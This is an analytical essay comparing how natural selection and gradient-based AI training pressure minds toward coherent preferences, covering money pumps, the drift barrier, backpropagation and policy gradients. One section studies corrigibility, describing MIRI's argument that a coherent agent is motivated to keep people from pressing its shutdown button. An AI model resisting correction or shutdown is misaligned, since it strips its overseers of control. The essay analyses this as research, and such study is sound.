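# Why gradient training and AI deployment may punish incoherence more than natural selection did

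## What is the argument from human incoherence?

The argument from human incoherence starts from the fact that people hold conflicting preferences and beliefs and sometimes suffer for it. Natural selection shaped human minds over a very long time without removing these conflicts. Some writers on AI safety conclude that the pressure on minds to be consistent is weak, so AI systems, which get their abilities from training, may stay inconsistent too. The question matters because many forecasts about advanced AI assume a system that pursues one well-ordered set of goals and resists attempts to change them.

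### Money pumps and Dutch books

Decision theorists usually measure consistency against an ideal agent, the expected-utility maximizer. This agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and each possible state of the world a probability. It values an act by multiplying the utility of each result by the probability of getting it and adding up the products, then chooses the act with the highest total. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit together as the ideal agent's do, even if it never calculates expected utilities, and incoherent if they depart from this in any way.

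A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives an example with fruit. Suppose an agent has an apple, and prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It will pay a trader one cent to swap the apple for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the apple. The agent then has the apple it began with and three cents less, and its preferences allow it to repeat the cycle.

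Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, explains that an agent that knew all the offers in advance could do better. It can foresee that once it holds the pear, it will pay to get the apple back. Accepting the pear therefore means ending up with the apple and less money. The agent prefers the quince to that, so it takes the quince and stops trading. But Gustafsson also describes an arrangement in which an agent that looks ahead still loses money. The agent holds the apple and gets three offers in turn: pay a cent and keep the apple, swap the apple for a pear, or swap the apple for a quince. Accepting any offer ends the game. If the agent reached the last offer, it would take the quince. Knowing this, it would accept the pear at the second offer, because it prefers pears to quinces. The first offer is therefore a choice between a pear and an apple that costs a cent, and the agent pays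 the cent. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by an agent's stated probabilities but together lose it money whatever happens. It exploits incoherent beliefs in the way a money pump exploits incoherent preferences. For example, an agent that gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60% will think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. It will therefore pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets that always returns $1.

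A person can spend money and end up where they began without being incoherent. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back, for example, may have wanted the trip. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has made a general version of this point: for any behaviour, some utility function ranks that behaviour highest. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so an agent may be losing by its own standards even if an observer could explain its behaviour as coherent.

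People do seem to lose by theirs. The best-known evidence is a choice problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, and Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a simplified version. Offered a sure $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the sure million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. Set the utility of getting nothing at zero and write u for the utility of a prize. Taking the sure million means that

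u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m).

Taking the 9% chance means that 0.09 × u($5m) > 0.1 × u($1m), and multiplying both sides by ten gives

0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m),

which is the reverse. No utility function fits someone who makes both choices.

This pattern can also cost money. Suppose a person holds a 10% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to swap it for a 9% chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice, rolled one after the other, settle the gamble. Nine times in ten, the first die rules out either prize, and she has wasted her cent. Otherwise, her choice is now between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. She prefers the sure million, so she pays a second cent to swap back. Either way, she ends up one or two cents poorer than if she had never swapped.

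How reliably people behave like this is less clear than Grace suggests when she calls humans "insistently incoherent" on the problem. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and judged the effect fragile. It tends to appear when payoffs are high and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state each lottery as a plain set of probabilities instead of as a lottery inside a lottery. But changing a choice because the same odds are described differently is itself incoherent, since an expected-utility maximizer responds only to the prizes and the odds. *Unifying Decision-Making* (2018), a review of evolutionary theories of bias, also cites, alongside Allais's result, a 1961 experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which people violated the axioms for beliefs and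 preferences together.

### Coherence pressure

Coherence pressure is any process that tends to make an agent more coherent because incoherence costs the agent, its maker or its lineage something. A theorem about money pumps changes no minds by itself. Grace sees three main routes by which the losses could do so:

- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and reforms them.
- The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, makes it more coherent.
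- Coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones.

Her main example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. If the program wanted both a good membership and a low price, but weighed the two differently at each step, then its own preferences give it a reason to change how it decides, and its makers also have a reason to change this.

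According to AI Impacts, to make itself coherent, an agent must first detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent must treat it as a reason to become coherent and be able to alter its own preferences. Grace, the page's primary author, concludes that the pressure toward coherence exists but, "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

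She worked out only the route through self-reform and expected the other two to be similar. This leaves a gap where a comparison of people and AI is most needed, in how natural selection and AI training produce agents. A developer who loses money because of a model's mistakes can respond without waiting for the model to notice them.

### The human precedent

Near the end of her essay Grace asks how strong the pressure is. Evidently not so strong, she answers, that humans or their artifacts are "whipped into coherence in mere hundreds of thousands of years". She says this in passing, in an essay whose main purpose is to show that the pressure is real. Set out in full, the inference would go something like this:

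1. Incoherent agents lose things they value, so a process that favours successful agents will to some degree favour coherent ones.
2. Natural selection is such a process, and it has worked on human minds for hundreds of thousands of years.
3. People are still incoherent.
4. So the coherence pressure on human minds has been weak compared with whatever worked against it.
5. The coherence pressure on trained AI systems resembles the pressure on human minds and is not much stronger.
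6. So trained AI systems may well stay incoherent, even after a great deal of training.

Grace uses the human precedent, stated in the third line, as evidence that coherence pressure is weak. The argument applies to AI only through the claim that the pressure on AI resembles the pressure on humans, and Grace does not argue for that claim.

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod comes closer to doing so in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), which challenges those who expect strongly coherent AI to explain why animals, people and large trained models are not strongly coherent. A sequel, *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* (2023), treats natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training AI models, as two examples of one kind of search, and predicts that both produce minds with many values that come into play in different contexts. DragonGod disputes only "strong coherence",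 which means having a single fixed utility function over states of the world, and an agent could lack that and still never fall for a money pump. But DragonGod makes the same inference from living minds to trained ones.

Human institutions seem to support the same conclusion. Bales (2023) observes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that company boards face ruthless competition and still decide by majority vote. Under this rule, three members who each have consistent preferences can form a board that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycle or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. This is decent evidence that a theoretically possible loss can put very little pressure on a group to become coherent.

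Bales also mentions a finding that many nonhuman animals come closer than people do to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. If that is right, human incoherence may have less to do with weak selection than with the complexity of human minds, which have more preferences to keep consistent. A very capable AI could be incoherent for the same reason, in which case the length of human evolution would be irrelevant.

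Grace qualifies her own remark in a footnote. Well-designed computers have done things that humans managed only after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so the length of time alone is a poor guide. The strength of the pressure towards coherence also depends on how difficult reform is, which depends on the machinery available for it. Other forces may also have favoured apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy, for instance, can benefit a social animal.

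More generally, some incoherence may be useful because accuracy and coherence can conflict. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, past a certain point, changes that make a thinker's judgements more accurate often make them less coherent. Arbital gives an example of how limited computing power can produce an inconsistency. A reasoner is asked how probable a theorem is, and then how probable it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the reasoner gives a higher probability the second time, although two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. Ruling out every error of this sort would take more computation than any real mind has. Selection for coherence may therefore have been quite strong but offset by opposing pressures, in which case lasting incoherence does not show that selection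 for coherence was weak.

The Arbital page argues for the opposite expectation about AI. Optimization that is strong and general enough should remove any incoherence that people could predict in advance and that does the agent real harm, since anything so visible is also easy to find and fix. This only requires that somebody notices the wasted money or some training process penalizes it, even if nobody is looking for irrationality as such. Someone who holds this view can accept that people are incoherent and reply that selection on humans was never strong or general enough. One commenter on DragonGod's first post argues roughly this, saying that people might have become coherent after another million years or two in an industrial society, but they are building more coherent successors first.

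### What it means for corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who introduced the term in 2014, argue that it is hard to reconcile with coherently pursuing a goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody replaces it, so a capable agent has a reason to protect its own. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a post that reproduces their argument, describes an AI that scores outcomes by one utility function until someone presses a button and by another afterwards. Until the button is pressed, the AI gets a better score by keeping people away from it. If a programmer combines the two functions into one that accounts for the button, the AI has a motive to cause or prevent the press, depending on which function is easier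 to score well on.

An incoherent agent might avoid the difficulty. It could work hard at a task in one context and yield to its developers in another, without an overall ranking that makes yielding a loss. If coherence pressure is weak, learned agents could stay incoherent, and developers would have more room to build corrigible ones. An agent's deference to its developers might not last under strong pressure.

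However, the connection between coherence and resistance to shutdown is loose. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that having goals does not lead to a drive for self-preservation without substantial further assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one counts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a formal design with a proof that it is corrigible in a one-round off-switch game, so coherence may not exclude corrigibility. Incoherence does not guarantee corrigibility either, because a system can have inconsistent preferences about unrelated matters and still resist being turned off.

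### How much a precedent can show

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much human incoherence should change anyone's opinion about AI. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are that coherence pressure on trained AI is weak and that it is strong, and the evidence is that people are incoherent. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

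Start with even odds. Suppose that if the pressure on AI is weak, people would turn out incoherent with probability 0.95. Suppose that if it is strong, the probability is only 0.3, because selection and training are much alike and a force able to straighten out trained models would probably have straightened out people too. Then the probability that the pressure on AI is weak becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.3) = 0.76.

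A move from 50% to 76% is substantial. Now suppose instead that selection was too blunt to remove human incoherence either way. People would then very likely be incoherent even if the pressure on AI is strong, say with probability 0.9, and the result is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 0.51.

Human incoherence now provides almost no evidence about AI, even though people are exactly as incoherent as before. Someone who finds the two accounts of selection equally plausible should use the midpoint, 0.6, which gives about 61%.

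A difference between AI and people counts against the precedent if it explains why people would stay incoherent even though the pressure on AI is strong. The fact that brains are made of cells and computers of silicon does not change the calculation by itself, so a critic of the precedent needs to do more than list differences.

Two proposed differences are of this kind. The first is that gradient descent makes finer corrections. Natural selection acts on the reproductive success of whole organisms and can leave a small disadvantage uncorrected, while gradient descent computes how a small change in each of a model's parameters would change the model's error, and adjusts them all. The second is that a developer runs one AI model as many identical copies. A swindler who finds an odd inconsistency in one person can exploit only that person, but a trick that works on one copy of a model should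 work on every other copy until the developer patches it.

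## How small a cost can natural selection detect?

A forager who loses food through a preference cycle may raise slightly fewer children. Natural selection can act on the cycle only through its effect on the number of children. The smallest effect that selection can act on depends mainly on population size, and population geneticists can give a rough figure for humans.

### From a life to a gene

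Selection favours genes whose carriers leave more surviving offspring. Everything that happens to a person can affect that number, including infections, injuries, droughts, the choice of a partner and many thousands of decisions about food, and the number doesn't show which of them made the difference. Suppose a woman trades her way round a cycle and loses a day's food, but years later picks a camp with clean water. She may well raise more children than a more consistent sister who camps elsewhere, and any genes that made her prone to the cycle will spread along with her others.

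All the genes that vary in the population share this one signal. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of one mutation that gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another that gives 1% more. An organism with only the first will very often outreproduce an organism with only the second, which hinders the second mutation's spread. Sexual reproduction eases the problem by reshuffling genes, so that over many generations a variant appears alongside many different genes and its own average effect begins to influence how common it becomes. But genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. According to the textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a helpful mutation close to a harmful one loses some, and sometimes all, of its advantage.

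Chance also affects which variants spread. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional difference a variant makes to reproductive success, so s = 0.01 means 1% more surviving offspring. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealized, freely mixing population in which chance would have as much influence as it has in the real one. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) uses a breeding population of about 10,000 for early *Homo sapiens*. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so a population of that size carries about 20,000 copies of each.

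Suppose a variant accounts for half of these copies. Chance differences in who has children, and in which copy each child inherits, typically raise or lower its share by about 0.35 percentage points in one generation. An advantage of s = 0.001 adds only 0.025 points, but it does so every generation. Its total effect grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the random changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. The two effects are equal after about 200 generations, and selection dominates from then on. With s = 0.00005, this would take 80,000 generations, and by then the variant has usually taken over or disappeared by chance. According to *Is there still evolution in the human population?*, a variant that takes over a population by chance alone needs about 4Ne generations to do so, or 40,000 here.

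### The drift barrier

The random movement is called genetic drift, and Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, use the name "drift barrier" for the limit it sets. Selection cannot remove a harmful variant unless the disadvantage exceeds 1/Ne in organisms with one copy of each gene, or half that in organisms with two. For humans the condition is

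s > 1/(2Ne) = 1/20,000 = 0.00005.

If the average parent has two surviving children, this is one extra child for every 10,000 carriers.

The barrier is a gradual one. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which *fixation of new alleles* sets out, gives the probability that a single new copy will eventually spread to everyone:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)).

Here s is the advantage of carrying one copy of the variant and 2s the advantage of carrying two, as in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*. This form of the formula assumes that the actual and effective population sizes are equal. A variant with no effect spreads with probability 1/20,000. A helpful variant exactly at the barrier is 2.3 times as likely to spread, and one with a tenth of its advantage is only about 10% more likely to spread than a variant with no effect.

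A variant with s = 0.001, twenty times the barrier, spreads with probability about 2s, or 0.2%, so on average it must arise 500 times to spread once. Copying errors affect each DNA base (one letter of the genetic code) about once in 100 million copies, so in this population an error at one particular base occurs about once in 5,000 generations. The expected wait for a variant that spreads is therefore 2.5 million generations if only that error has the required effect, or 2,500 if any of a thousand different errors would.

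A variant that does succeed still has to spread. Treating its growth as smooth, this takes about

(2/s) × ln(2N) = 2,000 × 9.9 ≈ 20,000 generations,

or half a million years at 25 years per generation. Smooth-growth formulas are inaccurate when a variant is very rare or nearly universal, as *How Long Does It Take to Fix a Favorable Mutation* (2020) points out. For variants that succeed, Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives a mean time of (4/s) × ln(2Ns). This comes to 12,000 generations, or about 7,400 if s in that formula is the advantage of carrying two copies. The time is shorter because the variants that survive tend to be those that multiplied quickly by luck at the start. It is still around 200,000 or 300,000 years.

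The barrier is approximate. Some geneticists treat a variant as neutral when Ne × s is below 1, as *GTDrift* does, which doubles the barrier to 0.0001. Uncertainty about Ne affects it much more. *Is there still evolution in the human population?* reports estimates for humans from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. The barrier would be 0.001 with an Ne of 500, as large as the advantage in the worked example, and 0.0000025 with an Ne of 200,000.

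### A gene against a preference cycle

Nobody has measured how much a preference cycle reduced an ancestral forager's fitness, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the cycle wastes one day's food a year, about 0.27% of the total, and the number of surviving children falls in proportion. The fitness loss is then 0.0027, more than fifty times the barrier, so selection could easily favor a mutation that abolished the cycle.

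But a single mutation is unlikely to eliminate a habit of thought. A mutation that made the cycle 1% less frequent would have an advantage of 0.000027, about half the barrier, so chance would mostly determine whether it spread. One that made the cycle 10% less frequent would have an advantage of 0.00027 and would spread about once in every 2,000 times it arose. So selection may be strong enough to remove a flaw that one mutation can fix, but almost unable to remove the same flaw if that takes a hundred mutations of small effect.

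That conclusion is too strong if many genes affect the trait, as they probably do for most human behaviour. *Polygenic dynamics underlying the response* (2023) notes that human genetic data show few signs of single new variants sweeping through the whole population. Selection can instead shift a trait by making many variants slightly more common. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse version. Although the advantage at each gene was only 0.4 of the drift barrier, the organisms ended up with the better version at about two-thirds of their genes instead of half, a share that a randomly assembled genome would practically never reach.

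This lets selection act on smaller advantages, but there is still a limit. Hledík and colleagues find that very weak selection changes each gene's odds of having the better version roughly in proportion to that version's advantage. At a hundredth of the barrier, the expected gain across 1,000 genes is about 5 better versions, while luck alone typically moves the total by 16. At a tenth of the barrier, the expected gain is about 50, clearly more than luck would typically produce. A mutation that made the cycle 1% less frequent might therefore matter after all if hundreds of other genes had similar effects, but one that made it 0.01% less frequent probably would not.

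### How much can selection store?

We can also measure how blunt selection is by how much information it can add to a species in a generation. One bit is enough information to halve a set of possibilities. In Yudkowsky's example, a couple has 16 children and 2 survive. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection supplies at most 3 bits. He estimated that a realistic figure for mammals is about 1 bit per generation, spread across the whole gene pool.

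Yudkowsky then tried to calculate how much useful DNA so little selection could protect from copying errors. He reasoned that each harmful mutation, however mild, must eventually take one death to remove. With one error per 100 million bases and one bit of selection, a species could then maintain about 100 million useful bases, or 25 megabytes. He wrote a simulation to check this, but its results didn't match. When the computer scientist Wei Dai rewrote the program, the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the error rate, which would be enough for the entire human genome to be useful. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky's mistake was to overlook that organisms with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so one death can remove many mutations at once. He withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still believed that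 about one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution.

The one-bit limit goes back to Kimura, and Robert Worden's 1995 version measured information by visible traits. If half a species has blue eyes and half brown, and later everyone has blue, the species has gained one bit. With n offspring per couple, Worden's limit is log₂(n/2) bits per generation for the entire species, and any one trait can gain only a fraction of that. As an illustration, he suggests a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain. At that rate, the human brain's design would have gained about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, over the two million years in which the brain expanded.

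The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Without recombination (the reshuffling of genes through sex), the population gains roughly 1 bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits, because the number of good sites varies by about √G between individuals and the less fit half dies each generation. For a genome of 100 million sites, that is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

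Worden replies that fitness is nothing like a sum. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme in it, so fitness is at least a product of many terms, and an eye or a brain works only if its parts fit together. The point about products is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's model keeps the fitter half of the population, and individuals rank in the same order whether we count their good sites or multiply together an equal small benefit for each one. The objection is much stronger where a change helps only in combination with others, as may well be usual in the wiring of a brain.

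Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound. The information gained in a generation is at most

k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The factor N is missing from the early bounds, which assumed strong selection on each gene. Strong selection spends much of its effect on how quickly a variant rises, when only the final outcome adds information. Weak selection on many genes wastes much less. With Ne = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains.

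Estimates of the speed limit range from a tenth of a bit to thousands of bits, so it is a poor explanation of why people are incoherent. Even Worden's kilobyte might be enough to encode a fix for one bad habit of choice. The drift barrier is a better argument because it applies to the benefit of that particular fix.

### The genome bottleneck

Anything natural selection preserves has to be stored in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, and each holds 2 bits because it can be one of four letters. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the entire body. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the genome could hold less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. Much of the genome is also repetitive, and Hledík and colleagues expect it to contain far less information than the maximum.

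Genes therefore specify how a brain grows and learns, while most of its connections depend on development and experience. No gene specifies that a person prefers apples to pears. A mutation that affects a preference cycle must work through something more general, such as how strongly the options on offer influence each other's appeal, so it will change many other choices too. If it makes some of those worse, the harm may outweigh the benefit of removing the cycle, in which case selection will keep the cycle. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more general point that each feature of a hominid brain had to fit into a handful of genes that bias how circuits form.

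The bottleneck could also favour coherence. The same supplement argues that scarce space makes selection strongly favour simple solutions, and that genuine friendship evolved partly because it took fewer genes than complete instructions for faking it. A single scale of value, on which the brain compares everything, would rule out preference cycles, and it might likewise take fewer genes than separate rules for food, mates and danger. We would need evidence from neuroscience, not just the size of the genome, to tell whether brains have such a scale.

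### Enough pressure, enough time

Some people who think about long-running AI agents argue more simply that evolution put little pressure on humans to stay consistent over long periods. They say early humans seldom needed to stay consistent for longer than a day, so the trouble people have with long projects shows little about how hard such consistency is to produce. Others reply that foragers had to plan months ahead about where to live, where to hunt and how to raise children, and that animals were preparing for the future, deliberately or not, long before farming. Defenders of the argument then accept that selection acted strongly on lasting attachments, stable attitudes and long-term memory, but say that the abstract reasoning needed for modern expert work has existed for only about 50,000 years.

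Both sides use "coherence" to mean staying on course over time, which is narrower than the decision theorist's sense. The two senses overlap, since a person with cyclical preferences will keep abandoning plans. The 50,000 years amount to 2,000 generations. A new mutation needs an advantage of about 1% to spread from one copy to everyone in that time, according to the smooth-growth formula above. A variant with s = 0.001 that began in 1% of the population would have reached only about 7%. So the narrow claim is plausible for skills such as keeping written probabilities consistent, but it fails for planning a season ahead, which was useful for long enough that selection could have acted on much smaller advantages.

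Selection has acted on animal brains in general for far longer, about 100 million generations over 500 million years by Worden's estimate. More time gives beneficial mutations a chance to arise and spread, but it does little about fitness disadvantages below the drift barrier, because harmful mutations keep arising and some keep spreading by luck. If mutation turns the better version of a gene into the worse one as often as the reverse, Kimura's formula implies that the better version will be the established one about 88% of the time when the fitness difference is at the barrier, and 55% of the time when it is a tenth of that, however long the process runs. In reality, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* reports estimates that 10 to 50% of mutations in multicellular species have harmful effects smaller than 0.00001, a fifth of the human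 barrier. A lasting bias toward harmful mutations can keep a trait away from its best value indefinitely, as *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (Lynch and Menor, 2025) shows for traits that depend on many linked genes.

Selection can act on smaller differences in larger populations. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *Wanted* to the random variation in how organisms develop and reproduce. Some distant ancestors of humans may have had much larger populations. At an Ne of one million, the barrier is 0.0000005, and people may have inherited basic decision-making mechanisms that selection refined under those conditions. This would fit the finding Bales mentions, that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms, although simpler preferences would also explain it.

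Selection can also change an organism's whole design, whereas training an AI model normally adjusts numbers within a structure that its engineers have fixed. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says in a footnote that this sometimes lets selection find deeper and more powerful tricks. A new mechanism for comparing options might have removed a whole class of inconsistencies at once, with a combined benefit far above the barrier. But such a mechanism would be hard to evolve. Worden considers an innovation that needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of any one individual getting all 40 bits right by luck is about one in a trillion, so the innovation must come in stages, perhaps ten of 4 bits each. In his example, each stage raises fitness by 2%. If the early stages of a more coherent mind brought no benefit until the later ones were in place, selection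 would not have favoured them.

These limits do little to explain why an inconsistency would persist if it substantially reduced fitness. A new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more children spreads about one time in fifty, and takes some 50,000 years to do it. Anyone who repeatedly chose worse hunting grounds because of a preference cycle would have been under selection of that strength, and helpful mutations would have had many chances to spread. Foragers can hardly have lost as much by choosing inconsistently between a 9% and a 10% chance of a prize. The limits of selection therefore explain only inconsistencies that did little harm in ancestral conditions, and these are weak evidence about AI. An inconsistency that survived despite giving foragers 1% fewer children would be much better evidence for the human precedent, unless it also had an offsetting benefit, as Grace allows that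 hypocrisy can.

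## How much more precisely does gradient descent assign blame?

Natural selection acts on a bad habit only through the number of children its carriers raise. A developer training an AI model has much better information, because they can use calculus to work out how every adjustable number in the model affects every measured mistake. This advantage is largest when the training data contain the right answer at each step. It shrinks when the model gets a single score for a long piece of work, as often happens now that developers train models to reason and to act as agents.

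### One backward pass

A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and passes the sums through simple functions. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The loss measures how bad that output is. To reduce the loss, gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes.

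Backpropagation calculates all these derivatives in one pass, starting from the loss and moving back through the network. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. With an input of 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5, the output is 3. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. The backward pass then has three steps:

- A small rise in the output raises the loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 times as much.
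- *b* multiplies 6, so a small rise in *b* raises the output 6 times as much. The derivative for *b* is 4 × 6 = 24.
- *a* multiplies 2, and *b* then halves the result, so a small rise in *a* raises the output by the same amount. The derivative for *a* is 4 × 1 = 4.

The program calculates the first 4 once and uses it for both parameters. The parameters of a deep network share most such intermediate results, so the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as producing the output, whether the network has two parameters or a trillion. Gradient descent then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by its derivative multiplied by a chosen step size.

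Without backpropagation, one could change a single parameter slightly, recompute the loss, and repeat this for every other parameter. A model with d parameters would need d trials. Changing all the parameters at random and favouring the changes that help is no cheaper. Suppose we try N random changes, weight each by how much it reduces the loss, and average them. The cosine of the angle between this average and the direction of steepest improvement is roughly

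1 / √(1 + d/N),

where 1 means that the directions agree and 0 that they are at right angles. With a billion parameters and 30 random changes, the cosine is 0.00017. Raising it to 0.7 takes a billion changes.

Gradient training is also noisy, because each batch is only a sample of the training data. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative blog post, suggests that the ratio of signal to noise sets the "resolution" of what a model can learn. Effects too small to stand out from the noise go uncorrected, much as selection cannot act on differences below the drift barrier. Engineers can lower this threshold by using larger batches or smaller steps, both of which average out more of the noise. The post points out that when engineers suddenly reduce the step size late in training, the loss drops quickly, as if the model could now pick up details that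 the noise had hidden.

### The fruit cycle as a training problem

Suppose an AI agent has the three trading habits from the fruit example, and agrees to each paid swap with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the training loss counts the fees whenever the agent goes all the way round, which ordinary training may not do. As a share of the full fee, the expected loss per round is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

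Networks usually represent a probability p by its logit, or log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The derivative of the loss with respect to each habit's logit is 0.729 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0729. One step with a learning rate of 1 lowers all three logits from 2.197 to 2.124, which lowers each probability to 0.893 and the loss to about 0.713. Fourteen such steps halve the loss. A parameter with no influence on the trades has a derivative of zero, so these steps don't change it.

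That first step makes the cycle about 2% less frequent, and gradient descent makes the change every time. In the earlier example of a forager who loses a day's food a year, a mutation with the same effect would be barely above the drift barrier, and chance would almost always eliminate it.

The correction is slower when a habit is nearly certain. If each probability is 0.999, the agent loses more, but the derivative is only about 0.001, and halving the loss takes about a thousand steps. Many training programs use optimizers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps for parameters with small gradients. This helps if the small gradient is steady, but not if it is much smaller than the noise.

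Removing the loss also doesn't determine which preferences the agent ends up with. Giving up any one of the three habits breaks the cycle, and each choice leaves a different ordering of the fruit. Gradient descent weakens the least certain habit fastest. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the derivatives are 0.026, 0.051 and 0.205, so the third habit weakens most quickly. If the three probabilities are equal, the habits weaken together and the agent moves towards refusing every trade. An agent that refuses every trade loses no money to the pump, but its choices no longer show any ranking of the fruit. This kind of training pushes the agent to stop losing money, and coherent preferences are only one way to do that.

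In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection writes into genes over a thousand generations. A rough calculation supports them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, with about 3 bits of storage for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. If a batch contains a million tokens and the model learns 3 bits from each, a thousand batches supply 3 billion bits. Even MacKay's generous estimate of 10,000 bits per generation gives selection only 10 million bits over a thousand generations. The 3 billion figure is an upper limit, however, and most of those bits concern which word comes next. Few of them need to concern whether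 the model's preferences are consistent with each other.

### One score for a whole attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and the training program rewards good results. The reward is often a single score for the whole attempt, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Backpropagation cannot trace this score through the test that produced it or through the outside world. The program instead uses a policy gradient, which changes the parameters in proportion to

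(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here R is the score, b is a baseline such as the average score, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token it chose at step t, given everything before it. ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to all the parameters, which backpropagation computes, and Σ adds them up over the attempt. The update makes every choice in the attempt more likely if the score is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

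On average, this blames the right habits. If the fruit trader scores −1 when it completes the cycle and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is zero, each completed cycle lowers each habit's logit by 0.1. The agent completes the cycle 72.9% of the time, so the average decrease is 0.0729, the same as before.

The update also changes decisions that had no effect on the score. Suppose the agent greets the trader half the time, and the greeting makes no difference. After a completed cycle, the update discourages whichever choice the agent made, to greet or not, and moves that logit by 0.5, five times as far as it moves the trading habits. The direction varies between attempts, so these changes partly cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the correction to each habit grows in proportion to that number. The correction overtakes this noise after about 34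 attempts, or nine if the baseline is the average score. If one parameter influences a trading habit and a thousand irrelevant decisions equally, the figure rises from nine to about 9,000.

Selection and drift compete in the same way. A good decision shares its attempt's score, just as a gene shares its carrier's fate. The difference is that once an update has assigned blame to a particular choice, rightly or wrongly, backpropagation still lets it adjust each parameter according to that parameter's influence on the choice.

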